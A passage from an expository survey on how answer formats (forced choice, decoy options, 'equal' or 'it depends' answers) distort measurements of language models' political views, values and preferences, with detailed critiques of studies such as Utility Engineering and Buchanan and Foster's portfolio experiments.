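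Stronger instructions affected models differently. When instructed that they had to pick an answer "or I will lose my job", the GPT-3.5 models answered most questions, but both versions of GPT-4 still gave few or no valid answers. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped once the prompt mentioned bad consequences. A comparison of models on a forced questionnaire can therefore leave out the models or statements for which forcing did not produce valid answers.

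Röttger and colleagues also asked two of the models to write freely, for example in a blog post, while still telling them to take a clear stance. On 19 of the 62 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed when choosing from the list but mostly disagreed when writing. Neither model switched the other way on any statement. Random variation would have produced changes in both directions, so at least one of the formats must have pushed the answers in one direction. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the list, though, because writing a blog post differs from picking an answer in other ways too.

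Small changes to the question affected GPT-3.5's responses even when the four answer options stayed the same. Across ten wordings that meant the same thing, it agreed with 23 of the statements under some wordings and disagreed with them under others. Its overall position stayed on the libertarian left, but was roughly twice as far from the centre under one wording as under another.

That gives some support to researchers who keep the fixed format. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), a study that gave models personas to imitate, defends the test by arguing that free text would be too expensive to collect across millions of responses, and that models lean the same way on many different questionnaires. The first reason is hard to dispute. The second is weaker if the other questionnaires also require models to pick a side, because their agreement then can't show how the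 format affects the answers.

In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) asked models for open-ended responses to 105 political statements, then had another model sort each response into one of four degrees of agreement or "prefer not to answer". GPT-3.5 avoided taking a position 92.55% of the time, and a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, 55.02%. The researchers gave avoidance its own category because a middle answer such as "maybe" is ambiguous, much as Sturgis and his co-authors had found with "neither".

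The researchers conclude that ordinary chatbots are less ideological than earlier studies claimed. This is right about what users see, since a model that avoids nearly every question expresses few political opinions. But the model might still lean one way if it had to choose, as it may when acting as an agent for a user. The researchers estimate the political lean of the remaining answers separately, using a statistical model that allows for differences between statements. However, the chatbot's lean on the statements it answers may differ from its lean on those it avoids. An opt-out creates the same problem when a model uses it mostly for certain kinds of request.

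Avoidance was also easy to remove. Two versions of GPT-3.5, one trained further on conservative material and the other on liberal material, avoided fewer than 2% of the questions. This training taught the models opinions as well as a willingness to state them, so their answers don't show what the original model would have said. But the drop in avoidance does show that a high avoidance rate can result from how developers trained a model to respond, so it is poor evidence that the model doesn't lean either way.

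### Removing an answer that is almost never used

In *Measuring the Machine*, Rebecca Johnson describes removing an answer from a question in the World Values Survey, an international study of people's values. The question was "How important is family in your life?", and the models answered for themselves. With "not at all important" on the list, a model might give "very important" a probability of 84% and "not very important" 7%. Without that option, which had attracted very little probability, those figures might become 75% and 15%.

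Removing the unused answer lowered the odds of "very important" over "not very important" from 12:1 to 5:1. Under Luce's rule, removing an answer cannot lower the shares of the rest, so "very important" should have stayed at 84% or risen slightly. The result also violates regularity, because putting the unused answer back makes "very important" more likely.

The evidence is weaker than those figures suggest. Johnson reports that models violated IIA repeatedly, but gives the numbers as an illustration and doesn't say how many questions were affected or how much the shifts varied. The 2022 work used Google's LaMDA and PaLM models, since retired, so nobody can repeat it exactly.

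The shift could also come from a change in how the model interprets the answers. Without "not at all important", "not very important" becomes the bottom of the scale, and a model may take it to cover everything from slight importance to none. In that case, it may value family exactly as before. This can explain a rise in "not very important", though it is harder to see why so much of the increase should come from "very important".

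An experimenter could check whether the model was using the list of answers to interpret the scale by telling it that the full scale runs down to "not at all important" but that this last answer is unavailable. If the probabilities return to roughly 84% and 7%, it probably was. The experimenter could also ask the model to choose between a job near one's family and a better-paid job far away. If changing the scale shifts the survey answers but not this choice, there is little reason to think that the underlying preference changed.

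The wording of an answer can also make a model more likely to choose it, regardless of the question. Johnson found that the models were more likely to choose "somewhat important" than "moderately important", and favoured positive answers in general. When she corrected for this on a question about religion, PaLM's probability for "very important" fell by about half. Some of what looks like a strong value may therefore be a tendency to choose common phrases, and changing the options can change which phrases are available.

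### When models imitate respondents

Studies in which models imitate people test newer models and show how much the method of collecting answers matters, though they can't reveal a model's own preferences. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had ten open-weight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families predict the political attitudes of real Americans and Germans. They compared eight ways of getting an answer from a fixed list. They also reversed the list's order and used either letters or the full text of each answer.

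A model that understood the list should give the same answer each time. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, reading the probabilities of the first token gave 0.27. Restricting the output to one of the valid answers raised agreement to 0.74, and letting the model write freely before classifying its text gave 0.76. For models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, no method exceeded 0.34. Some of the apparent instability in survey answers may come from the common practice of reading the first token, rather than from the model's response to the question.

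Newer models can also predict neutral answers too rarely. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) gave three models the age, education, party and other characteristics of 340 Americans, and asked how each person had answered a question about whether vaccines are safe. 26% of them had chosen "neither agree nor disagree", but GPT-5.4-mini predicted that answer for nobody, Gemini 3 Flash for 1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 5%.

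GPT-5.4-mini put 86% of people in the middle on a three-point question about confidence in the government's oversight of vaccine safety, so the models were not avoiding the middle of every scale. A more likely explanation for the near-zero rates of neutral answers is that each prediction was a single best guess. If every person in a group has a 26% chance of answering "neither" and a higher chance of agreeing, the best guess for each of them is "agree", and the total contains no neutral answers. Asking for a probability for every answer avoids this, and that method best reproduced the spread of people's answers in the comparison by Ahnert and colleagues. The near-zero rates are therefore not evidence that these models would avoid a neutral answer when giving their own.

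## Experiments that add an extra option

A "don't know" option lets respondents avoid choosing between the other answers, while an extra product or task gives them another alternative to choose. Under Luce's rule, adding an alternative that almost nobody picks should barely change how often the others are picked. Many experiments therefore add one that is clearly worse than an existing option.

### Decoys and compromises in human choice

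One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose among beers, cars, televisions and three other kinds of product, with each option described by two numbers. One beer cost $1.80 for a six-pack and was rated 50 out of 100 for quality, while another cost $2.60 and was rated 70. Some students also saw a third beer that cost $1.80 and was rated 40. The first beer dominates the third, but the second doesn't, because it costs more. Marketing researchers call the third beer a *decoy* and the option that dominates it the *target*.

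Adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average, or about 0.4 in log-odds starting from an even split. The target's share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons, which violates regularity, the principle that adding an option should not increase another option's share. Only about 2% of choices went to the decoy. The effect was weaker when 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, as the targets' share fell only from 56% to 53%, perhaps because many students repeated their earlier answers.

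One explanation is that the decoy makes the target's weakness look smaller. Next to a beer rated 40, the gap between 50 and 70 may seem less serious. Decoys that extended the range in this way raised the target's share by 13 points, while decoys that only added a price between the two existing ones raised it by 4. But a decoy rated 30 worked no better than one rated 40, so this can't be the whole explanation.

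People tend to favour an option more when it is the middle one. Itamar Simonson described this *compromise effect* in 1989, and it doesn't need a dominated option. Suppose the third beer costs $3.40 and has a rating of 90. Each beer now has an advantage over the other two, and the $2.60 beer is the middle option.

Later attempts to reproduce the decoy effect often failed. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 38 studies and found that the effect depended heavily on the format of the options. In one study, people chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516. Adding a 23% chance of $507 doubled the share who chose the $516 gamble, from 14% to 28%. When a shaded wheel showed the chances instead of a number, that share rose only from 24% to 26%.

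The effect appeared in four of the five studies that described the options with numbers alone. It appeared in two of the five that added a picture or a verbal description to the numbers, and in none of the 27 in which people could taste, see or otherwise judge some feature without a number. Adding a bad option sometimes made people less likely to choose the one it resembled. For example, adding a brand named Duck Fart Spring Water cut the share of an ordinary spring water from 70% to 52%. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (Yang and Lynn, 2014) reports only 11 reliable effects in 91 attempts.

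Simonson, in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, replied that the effect naturally disappears when people care more about something else or are unlikely to notice that one option dominates another. This is a fair defence of the effect's existence, but it also implies that the effect depends on conditions many real choices don't meet.

Experiments on language models often meet the conditions for a decoy effect, because a prompt can describe every option with two numbers. Menus of tasks usually describe the options in words instead. Frederick and colleagues reproduced one earlier result when they gave quality ratings alongside verbal descriptions, but not with the descriptions alone. If models behave like people here, a decoy should matter more in a choice between portfolios described by numbers than in a choice between tasks such as helping a tenant and writing metaphors.

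### Decoys in older language models

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) had models choose between two phones, cars, frying pans or properties, each with a price and a quality rating. They then added a decoy, a third option meant to make one of the original two (the target) more attractive. They measured how much the decoy changed the share of choices that went to the target, and concluded that training models to follow instructions introduces or strengthens biases of this kind.

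The decoy scores are hard to interpret. A model that picks at random would score −0.17, because the target's share falls from a half to a third when a third option is added. The original GPT-3 scored close to this, with −0.15 when the target was the more expensive product and −0.17 when it was the cheaper one. Flan-T5, which was trained to follow instructions, scored +0.20 when the target was cheaper but −0.18 when it was more expensive. A decoy effect should raise the target's share in both cases. Flan-T5 seems to have shifted towards the cheaper product whichever one the decoy favoured, unless some of the choices the more expensive target lost went to the decoy.

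Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, found a clearer effect. They instructed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters, for example for a nursing job that required two equally important skills. One candidate had three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, and the other had the reverse. The decoy had two and five, so only the first candidate had more experience than the decoy in both skills. The researchers averaged the results over all six orders of the candidates.

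The decoy raised the target's probability for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for five of the six with GPT-4. The exception was the mechanical engineer job, where the effect appeared once the decoy had the same degree as the target. When the other candidate dominated the decoy, that candidate gained instead, which rules out a general drift like the one Flan-T5 showed. GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an applicant could exploit the decoy effect by sending a second, weaker CV.

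A long warning that explained the decoy effect and gave an example did not significantly change the effect on average. With GPT-4, it reduced or reversed the effect for two jobs and slightly increased it for the others.

These results show that a decoy can determine the choice between two closely matched options. They are weaker evidence about clear preferences, because the prompt made the two candidates equally good. A recruiter with no preference between them could use the decoy to break the tie without changing any ranking. The models are also several generations old, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to current systems.

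The same method would work for tasks. Sorting a list of 80 words is a decoy for sorting a list of 40 if the model prefers shorter lists, and a task with eight metaphors is a decoy for one with four if it prefers fewer. When the model chooses between the 40-word list and the four metaphors, the decoy effect predicts that adding the 80-word list will make it choose the 40-word list more often, and that adding the eight-metaphor task will make it choose the four metaphors more often. If both additions favor the same task, something other than the decoy effect is responsible.

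### A third portfolio that both others dominate

Valkanova and Yordanov found that adding a candidate dominated by both rivals had little influence on the choice between those two. Buchanan and Foster used the same kind of option to test the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and found that it often greatly changed the odds between the other options.

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models without extended reasoning. Seven had public weights, and the other five were closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each prompt offered investment portfolios described by an expected return, between 2% and 18%, and a standard deviation, a measure of risk, between 10% and 55%. The model had to answer with one letter. One pair offered a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. Some menus added a third portfolio that always had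 a lower return and a higher risk than either of the others, such as 4% and 25%. Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders to correct for position, and made a similar correction for the menus of three.

Their IIA index starts from the shift in log-odds when the third portfolio joins the menu. If $P$ is a probability on the menu of two and $P'$ a probability on the menu of three, then

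$$D = \ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} - \ln\frac{P'(A)}{P'(B)}, \qquad \text{index} = \frac{2}{1+e^{|D|}}$$

An index of 1 means the odds did not change, and an index of 0.5 means they changed by a factor of three. The averages ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. Among the closed models, GPT-4o had the lowest at 0.301 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite the highest at 0.802.

The models did much better on two other tests. *Monotonicity* requires a model to be more likely to choose a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk, and all twelve models scored a perfect 1.000. Eleven models scored at least 0.957 on transitivity, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.857. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's preferences are relatively stable in order but not in strength.

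This contrast comes partly from the scoring. A model passes the monotonicity and transitivity tests if the right option is ahead by any margin, but the IIA index drops with every change in the margin, even if the same option stays ahead. The pass-or-fail tests also used only menus of two, so they can't show whether adding a third option changes the order. The average IIA index can't show this either. A direct test would count how often the third option changed which portfolio was ahead.

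### What the IIA index measures

The index can give a better score to a reversed preference than to one that hardly changed in practice. Suppose the log-odds in favour of one portfolio fall from 6 to 4 when the third option appears. The index is $2/(1+e^2)$, or about 0.24, which is a poor score, although the favourite's share, leaving the third option aside, has only fallen from 99.8% to 98.2%. If the log-odds instead fall from 0.5 to −0.5, the index is 0.54, even though the favourite has dropped from 62% to 38% and lost its lead.

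The index uses the absolute size of the shift, so it also doesn't show its direction. Two different effects could therefore produce the same index. An extra option might make a model a little less decisive about everything, which would shrink every gap but never change the order. Or it might always push the model towards the safer portfolio, which would leave many choices unchanged and reverse the close ones.

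Comparing models is even harder, because they differ in how strongly their logits respond to the same difference between portfolios. Buchanan and Foster estimate this *scale parameter* for each model from menus of two. It was 1.482 for Gemma 4 and 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B. For Gemma 4, one more percentage point of expected return, with their measure of risk held fixed, therefore raises a portfolio's logit by about 1.5. A model with a larger scale has more extreme log-odds to begin with, so the same change in how it values the portfolios produces a larger shift and a lower index.

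Dividing the shift by the scale parameter expresses it in percentage points of return. The table does this for the seven models with public weights:

| Model | IIA index | Implied shift in log-odds | Scale parameter | Shift in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 0.16 | 0.039 | 4.1 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.824 | 0.36 | 0.098 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 0.48 | 0.162 | 3.0 |
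| Qwen3 8B | 0.644 | 0.74 | 0.311 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 1.63 | 0.249 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.322 | 1.65 | 0.632 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 2.73 | 1.482 | 1.8 |

The order of Gemma 4 and Llama 3.1 8B reverses, with the third portfolio mattering about as much as 1.8 points of return for Gemma 4 and 4.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Apart from Gemma 2, the models' ranking on the index is exactly the reverse of their ranking on scale, so the index seems to measure mostly how extreme a model's probabilities are.

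This calculation is rough because it uses averages. The shift implied by an average index is smaller than the average shift, and the gap depends on how much the shifts vary between menus. The rescaled figures also measure something different from the index. The shift in log-odds is useful for predicting a model's probabilities, and the last column shows how large an improvement would offset the third option.

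Buchanan and Foster's training experiment partly supports the point about scale. They trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards the same attitude to risk but with scale parameters of 1, 2 and 4. The IIA index was 0.948, 0.857 and 0.496 respectively. If the shifts had grown only in proportion to the scale, the last two values would have been about 0.90 and 0.80. The copies with larger scales were therefore less stable even after adjusting for scale.

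The prompt's wording also affected the results. Rewriting the prompt as a compact table raised Gemma 4's index from 0.122 to 0.281 and lowered the implied shift by almost one.

Training can also make a model's odds more stable. Buchanan and Foster trained a copy of the Llama model to be nearly neutral towards risk, and its index was 0.355. Another version scored 0.948 after training that also penalised it for favouring a label and for changing the odds when a dominated portfolio appeared. This shows that the instability isn't built into the model. However, a researcher who trains a model to give consistent answers is no longer measuring the model's original preferences.

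### When the label is the only difference

Buchanan and Foster suggest that the failures of IIA are closely related to the bias they found between identical portfolios, which differ only in their label and position in the list. Gemma 4 did badly on both tests. But Ministral 3 also had a strong bias and still scored 0.824 on IIA, while Gemma 2 had little bias but scored only 0.327. Across the twelve models, the correlation between the two indices is only about 0.24. Both indices also share the problem of scale, which could produce some correlation even if the failures had separate causes.

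A model's bias between identical portfolios poorly predicts its bias between different ones. Gemma 4's scores imply an average gap of more than 10 in log-odds between two labels for the same portfolio, while the average effect of position in pairs of different portfolios was about 0.6. A model may follow a rule for ties that it seldom uses otherwise, which could be how it expresses indifference.

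Buchanan and Foster also found that a portfolio's position in the list mattered most when the model had the least reason to prefer either portfolio, which supports this interpretation. They swapped the order of the two portfolios and counted how often each of the seven models with public weights picked the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio dominated the other. It happened in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% of those where the fitted preferences valued the two portfolios equally.

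In the four models that Buchanan and Foster asked to explain their choice before answering, the average effect of position increased, from 0.17 to 2.63 in log-odds for Llama 3.1 8B. The scale parameter also rose in all four, so reasoning could lower the IIA index even if the order of preferences stayed just as stable. The IIA scores come only from immediate, one-letter answers.

### Longer lists and separate yes/no questions

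Rajput and colleagues tested IIA with far more data and a better control for noise, though not on preferences. They studied Jev, a commercial model that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each. The tasks had correct answers, such as identifying from a short message what a bank customer wants. Before the main run, they registered their predictions and froze the test items and analysis code. They then made 299,463 calls to the model.

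For each message, the experiment compared the correct label with the strongest wrong one, then added a third. It measured how much this shifted the log-odds between the first two labels on the 647 items where both had a real chance of being chosen, and subtracted the variation between identical calls. The typical shift on the two main datasets was between 0.20 and 0.52. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, shifted the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23.

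The shifts rarely changed the answer. For the bank messages, adding an ordinary third label changed the top choice in 5% to 6% of cases, while repeating the same call changed it in 1%. Among the close cases, adding the label changed it in 14% to 16%.

Adding a label similar to the wrong answer took probability from the wrong answer and moved the odds towards the correct label by 0.10. This is a similarity effect like the one in Debreu's music example. A decoy effect would have moved the odds the other way. The test does not rule out decoy effects in Jev, however, because the similar labels were not inferior versions of the wrong answer.

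When offered a paraphrase of the wrong answer as an extra option, Jev treated the two wordings as partial substitutes. This result falls between the predictions of Luce's rule and elimination by aspects, the two theories the experiment was meant to distinguish. The correct label's probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas Luce's rule predicts a fall to about 49%. But the paraphrase received only about a third of the two wordings' combined probability, not the half that elimination by aspects predicts.

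Longer lists made the problem worse. When the extra options came from unrelated subjects, the typical shift from a menu of two was 0.26 with four options and 1.02 with 255. A shift of 1.02 could move an option's probability from 70% to between about 46% and 86%.

Rajput and colleagues tested asking a separate yes/no question about each option as a remedy. Adding options then changed the log ratio of two "yes" probabilities by at most about 0.02. However, picking the option with the highest "yes" probability gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than asking Jev to choose from the list. The gap was larger with 128 options, where the yes/no method was right 69% of the time and choosing from the list was right 85% of the time. Comparing options directly evidently helps Jev find the right one, but it also makes the odds depend on the list.

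Applying this remedy to preferences would be harder because, unlike the accuracy test, they have no answer key. If a model says "yes" more readily to sorting but picks the metaphors from a list, there is no way to check which result is better. A model might also say "yes" to almost everything, so its answers would barely distinguish the tasks. The separate questions would still be a useful check, because they show how a model rates each task when no other is offered.

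Ordinary language models may be less stable than Jev. Rajput and colleagues also gave the lists to Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a small model without instruction training, and measured the probability it gave each option's name. Adding one option typically moved the odds by 0.70 to 1.10, compared with only 0.01 to 0.03 for Kev-4B, which scores each option separately.

### Does the order survive?

An added option can reverse a preference only if it shifts the log-odds against the favourite by more than the favourite's original lead. A shift of 0.3, which is typical of Jev with one similar label added, can do this only if the favourite was winning less than 57% of the time. A shift of 1.6, as implied for Gemma 2, could reverse a preference if the favourite was winning up to about 83% of the time, which would include the example of a model that picks the metaphors over sorting in 75% of trials.

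Many of the preferences in Buchanan and Foster's experiment were stronger than that. When the two portfolios traded return against risk, the gap averaged 4.2 in log-odds across the seven models with public weights, or a win rate of 98.5%. When the fitted preferences valued the two portfolios equally, the gap averaged 1.8. Most of the clear preferences should therefore keep their order when a dominated portfolio is added, though this is inferred from averages, not from a count of reversals.

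*Rigel-Ladon* gives more direct evidence that order is the more stable of the two, again for tasks with correct answers. It tested Laya, an open model that does much the same job as Jev. Each doubling of the number of options moved the log-odds between the correct answer and a fixed rival by 0.24 to 2.07. Even so, combining Laya's choices between pairs of options predicted its accuracy on longer lists to within 4.7 percentage points, though the same method missed the probability of the correct answer by 9 to 23 points.

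An added option usually preserves the order of a clear preference but often changes its strength. When two options are nearly tied, the order is unreliable too, and a well-placed decoy can decide which one the model chooses. A researcher who finds that a model prefers the metaphors 75% of the time should therefore treat that figure as specific to the options offered, and repeat the choice with several different alternatives before relying even on the order. The evidence so far comes from portfolios, products, job candidates and questions with correct answers, where it is fairly easy to say what makes one option better. There are fewer common measures for comparing tasks as different as writing metaphors and helping a tenant, which may leave less room for a decoy but may also produce more near-ties.

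## Experiments that let models say "equal", "it depends" or "neither"

Researchers add neutral options partly to tell near-ties from clear preferences. But a model may choose "equal" or "it depends" for reasons unrelated to how close the options are. The results also depend on how researchers handle those answers.

### When people may decline to choose

Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, ran seven studies to test one possible explanation for why shoppers often leave without buying anything, which is that people put off a choice when no option has a decisive advantage. Under Luce's rule, letting people defer should not change the odds of choosing one product over another, but Dhar and Simonson (2003) found that it did. When people could decline to choose, options that they pick to avoid a hard tradeoff, such as the middle one of three, lost a disproportionate number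 of choices. The decoy effect also grew stronger.

*Rejectable Choice Sets* argues that a no-choice option can alter what people choose even if nobody takes it. Someone who can decline every product has to judge whether each one is good enough, as well as which is best. A low abstention rate therefore doesn't prove that the neutral option had no effect.

Being able to defer also seems to make the remaining choices more consistent. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments with real goods in which some people had to choose and others could pay a small cost to defer. They looked for contradictions, such as choosing good A when B was available in one choice and B when A was available in another. Before any exclusions, 56% of the 130 people who had to choose made no such contradictions, compared with 72% of the 215 who could defer. Part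 of the gap may arise because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves.

Health researchers face the same question when they ask patients to choose between treatments. Stamuli and Ali (2022), in *An Empirical Comparison of Data From Forced vs Non-Forced Choices*, gave 561 breast cancer patients 16 choices between treatment A, treatment B and no treatment. Those who chose no treatment then had to pick A or B, which allowed a comparison of the two formats in the same people. The patients' priorities were in the same order in both formats, with avoiding severe pain first. But severe pain and severe loss of wellbeing carried less weight in the forced data, which changed the estimates of how much patients would pay to avoid them.

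"Equal" and "I can't compare them" are also different answers. Gerasimou (2021) separately measures people's indifference between options and their inability to compare them, and argues that allowing for both can make models of how people choose more accurate. Most experiments on language models don't offer either answer.

### The case for forcing a choice

*Utility Engineering* is the best-known example of a forced-choice study. Mazeika and colleagues described two outcomes, such as receiving a ceramic coffee mug and physicists discovering a new particle, asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". They asked in both orders and pooled the counts. Then they fitted a *Thurstonian model*, a relative of the Bradley–Terry model in which each outcome's utility varies from one choice to the next along a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and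 standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$P(x \text{ beats } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have means 0.5 apart and a standard deviation of 0.5 each, the one with the higher mean wins about 76% of the time. The fit was closer for models that scored higher on a general knowledge test, with a correlation of −0.77 between test accuracy and fit error. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models have more coherent and more complete preferences.

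The claim about completeness is hard to support when the only permitted answers are "A" and "B". The paper acknowledges that an agent might not decide between every pair of outcomes, but a model limited to those answers cannot report that it is undecided. The forced choices can still show that larger models choose more decisively.

In an online discussion of the paper, Mazeika defended the forced-choice format by arguing that indifferent people also have to pick something, and might pick at random or always take the first option. Pooling both orders turns either habit into an even split, which the fitted model correctly treats as equal utility. On this view, an order effect is how a model shows indifference when it has no other way. Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiments lend some support, since position mattered most when the two portfolios had equal value under the fitted preferences.

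The defence has two gaps. First, a model with an indeterminate preference could also choose by position, which would produce the same even split as indifference. Second, pooling the two orders cancels only tie-breaking rules that depend on position. If an indifferent model breaks ties by picking, say, the option that sounds kinder, it will pick that option in both orders, and the fit will show a preference.

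### What happens to the people not chosen

*Utility Engineering* also used the models' utilities to calculate exchange rates between lives in different groups. The researchers varied how many people an outcome saved, fitted a curve for each group, and used the curves to find the numbers at which a model valued two groups equally. A critic reran part of this with the released code and found that, with the original wording, GPT-4o valued one atheist life as much as 5.9 Christian lives.

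In that wording, the model chooses between, for example, 600 Christians saved from terminal illness and 500 Muslims saved, and isn't told what happens to the other group. The critic's version stated what happened to both groups in each option, so saving the 600 Christians meant that the 500 Muslims died. The rate fell from 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4, and the rate between American and Japanese lives fell from 6.2 to 1.7. GPT-4o still ranked Muslims above atheists and atheists above Christians, and Nigerians above Japanese people and Japanese people above Americans.

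Mazeika replied that the two prompts describe different states of the world, so the utilities need not match. In the original prompt, the model compares two pieces of news against an assumed baseline, and news that one group survived doesn't mean that the other died. This is a reasonable defence of the fitted utilities, but it weakens the claim by Mazeika and colleagues that models "are willing to trade 2 lives in Norway for 1 life in Tanzania", because a trade involves giving something up and only the reworded prompt includes what the model gives up.

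Later in the exchange, Mazeika argued that the illness questions already implied a choice between the groups. If so, the two prompts mean the same thing and the drop from 5.9 to 1.4 is a framing effect. Either way, the original figure poorly predicts the tradeoffs GPT-4o would make between lives. Mazeika also reported that letting models reason before answering brought the rates much closer to one.

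The only options in this dispute were "A" and "B". The dispute is still relevant to neutral answers because these options also give a model no way to mark a question as ambiguous, so its guess about the meaning becomes part of its measured preference.

### Neutral answers when models rank values

Mahajan and colleagues directly tested what happens when models can choose neutral answers. They compared the values that 24 models endorse in the abstract with the values behind their choices in written dilemmas. The 16 values included truthfulness, privacy, justice and creativity.

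For the stated ranking, the researchers asked each model which of two values should generally take priority. They asked about every pair in both orders and five wordings, for a total of 1,200 questions per model. For the revealed ranking, they used 3,000 dilemmas written for an earlier study, such as one about an AI system monitoring a clinical trial. Each dilemma offered two actions, which another language model had labelled with the values they support. When the tested model chose an action, that action's values got a win and the other action's values got a loss. The researchers then converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings.

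The neutral answers were "equal" and "it depends / I cannot decide". The researchers compared three designs that offered these answers in neither part, only in the abstract questions, or in both parts. They dropped every neutral answer before ranking the values.

Models often chose the neutral answers. In the abstract questions, the abstention rate ranged from 48.2% to 100%. Models differed more in the dilemmas. The Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models still mostly picked an action, two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model almost never picked one, and Gemma 3 4B answered "equal" about 70% of the time.

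To compare the two rankings, the researchers used *Spearman's rank correlation*, which is 1 when two rankings match, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. If $d$ is the difference between a value's two ranks, then for 16 values without ties

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{680}$$

When both parts forced a choice, the correlation between the two rankings of values varied widely across models and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. Allowing neutral answers only in the abstract questions raised it to about 0.7 for that model, and also raised it markedly for many others. The typical gap between a value's positions in the two rankings shrank from almost six places to about three and a half, compared with six and a half for unrelated rankings. When both parts allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

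The same model can therefore seem to act on its stated values or to ignore them, depending on which answers it is offered. The researchers also found that the correlation rose with a model's general capability, but only in the design that offered neutral answers in the abstract questions. That result comes from 16 models and is fragile, since the association was significant when they compared ranks ($p = 0.02$) but not when they compared the scores themselves ($p = 0.11$).

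### Why neutral answers helped one ranking and spoiled the other

The researchers attribute the improvement to neutral answers filtering out weak comparisons. Suppose a model clearly puts truthfulness above creativity but has no settled view on privacy against respect. A forced choice gives both comparisons the same weight, even though the second answer may reflect little more than the wording. If the model can answer "it depends" to the second, the ranking is based on the comparisons where it has a clear view.

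This is plausible, but the extra options could also have changed the answers, as adding a third portfolio did. One check would be to remove from the forced answers the pairs on which the model abstained when it could, then recalculate the correlation. If it rises from 0.2 to 0.7, filtering explains the improvement. If it barely moves, the extra options must have changed which value the model picked.

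In the dilemmas, the trouble is largely that neutral answers leave little data. The researchers excluded models that gave neutral answers more than 99% of the time, but a model that is neutral 99% of the time leaves only 30 of the 3,000 dilemmas for ranking 16 values, and one that is neutral 95% of the time leaves only 150. A ranking based on so few choices is mostly noise. Two unrelated rankings of 16 items have a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5 about one time in twenty, so some negative correlations would occur by chance.

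The remaining dilemmas are also unlikely to be typical, so too little data may not be the whole problem. If a model abstains on hard dilemmas, only the lopsided ones remain, and this selection can reverse an average even when every underlying preference is stable. The stated ranking has a similar weakness because it uses each value's share of wins. Forced choice compares every pair of values equally often, but removing the neutral answers can upset that balance. Creativity might then rank near the top because the only clear answers about it were wins over adaptability. A Bradley–Terry fit would account for the strength of each value's opponents.

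Two methodological details could also have inflated the abstention rates. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so each model gave its most likely response. A model that would otherwise answer "it depends" 51% of the time on every question, and name a value the other 49%, could then show an abstention rate of 100%. The neutral answers also always came third and fourth, so position bias is another possible cause.

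"It depends" also means different things in the two parts. Whether privacy should generally come before security depends on the case, so a model can give that answer and still have a settled preference in any particular case. A dilemma describes a particular case, so abstaining there is better evidence that the model has no settled preference, though it may also mean that the dilemma leaves out something important.

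Mahajan and colleagues also tested the link between stated values and choices by putting each model's own stated ranking into its instructions and telling it always to follow the higher value. This rarely raised the correlation, and lowered it for all the Claude models. The result is hard to interpret, because a model could follow the instruction faithfully and still score poorly if it disagreed with the labels about which values an action serves.

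The researchers conclude that future studies should model neutral answers instead of discarding them. One way to do this is a version of the Bradley–Terry model that the statistician Roger Davidson proposed in 1970. If $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the strengths of two options, then

$$P(\text{equal}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{v_A v_B}}{v_A + v_B + \nu\sqrt{v_A v_B}}$$

where $\nu$ measures how readily the chooser declares a tie. With $\nu = 2$, the model answers "equal" 50% of the time when the options are evenly matched, 37.5% when one is nine times as strong, and 17% when one is 99 times as strong. A neutral answer then becomes evidence that two options are close. Whether that is the right way to read it depends on why the model gave it.

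### Neutral answers in tests of social bias

Tests of social bias seem to give a very different result. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two people, such as a man and a woman, when nothing in the question favoured either. They then added "Prefer not to answer" as a third option. Their main analysis covers ten models with public weights. Each model reasoned before answering and gave 25 answers to every prompt in both orders.

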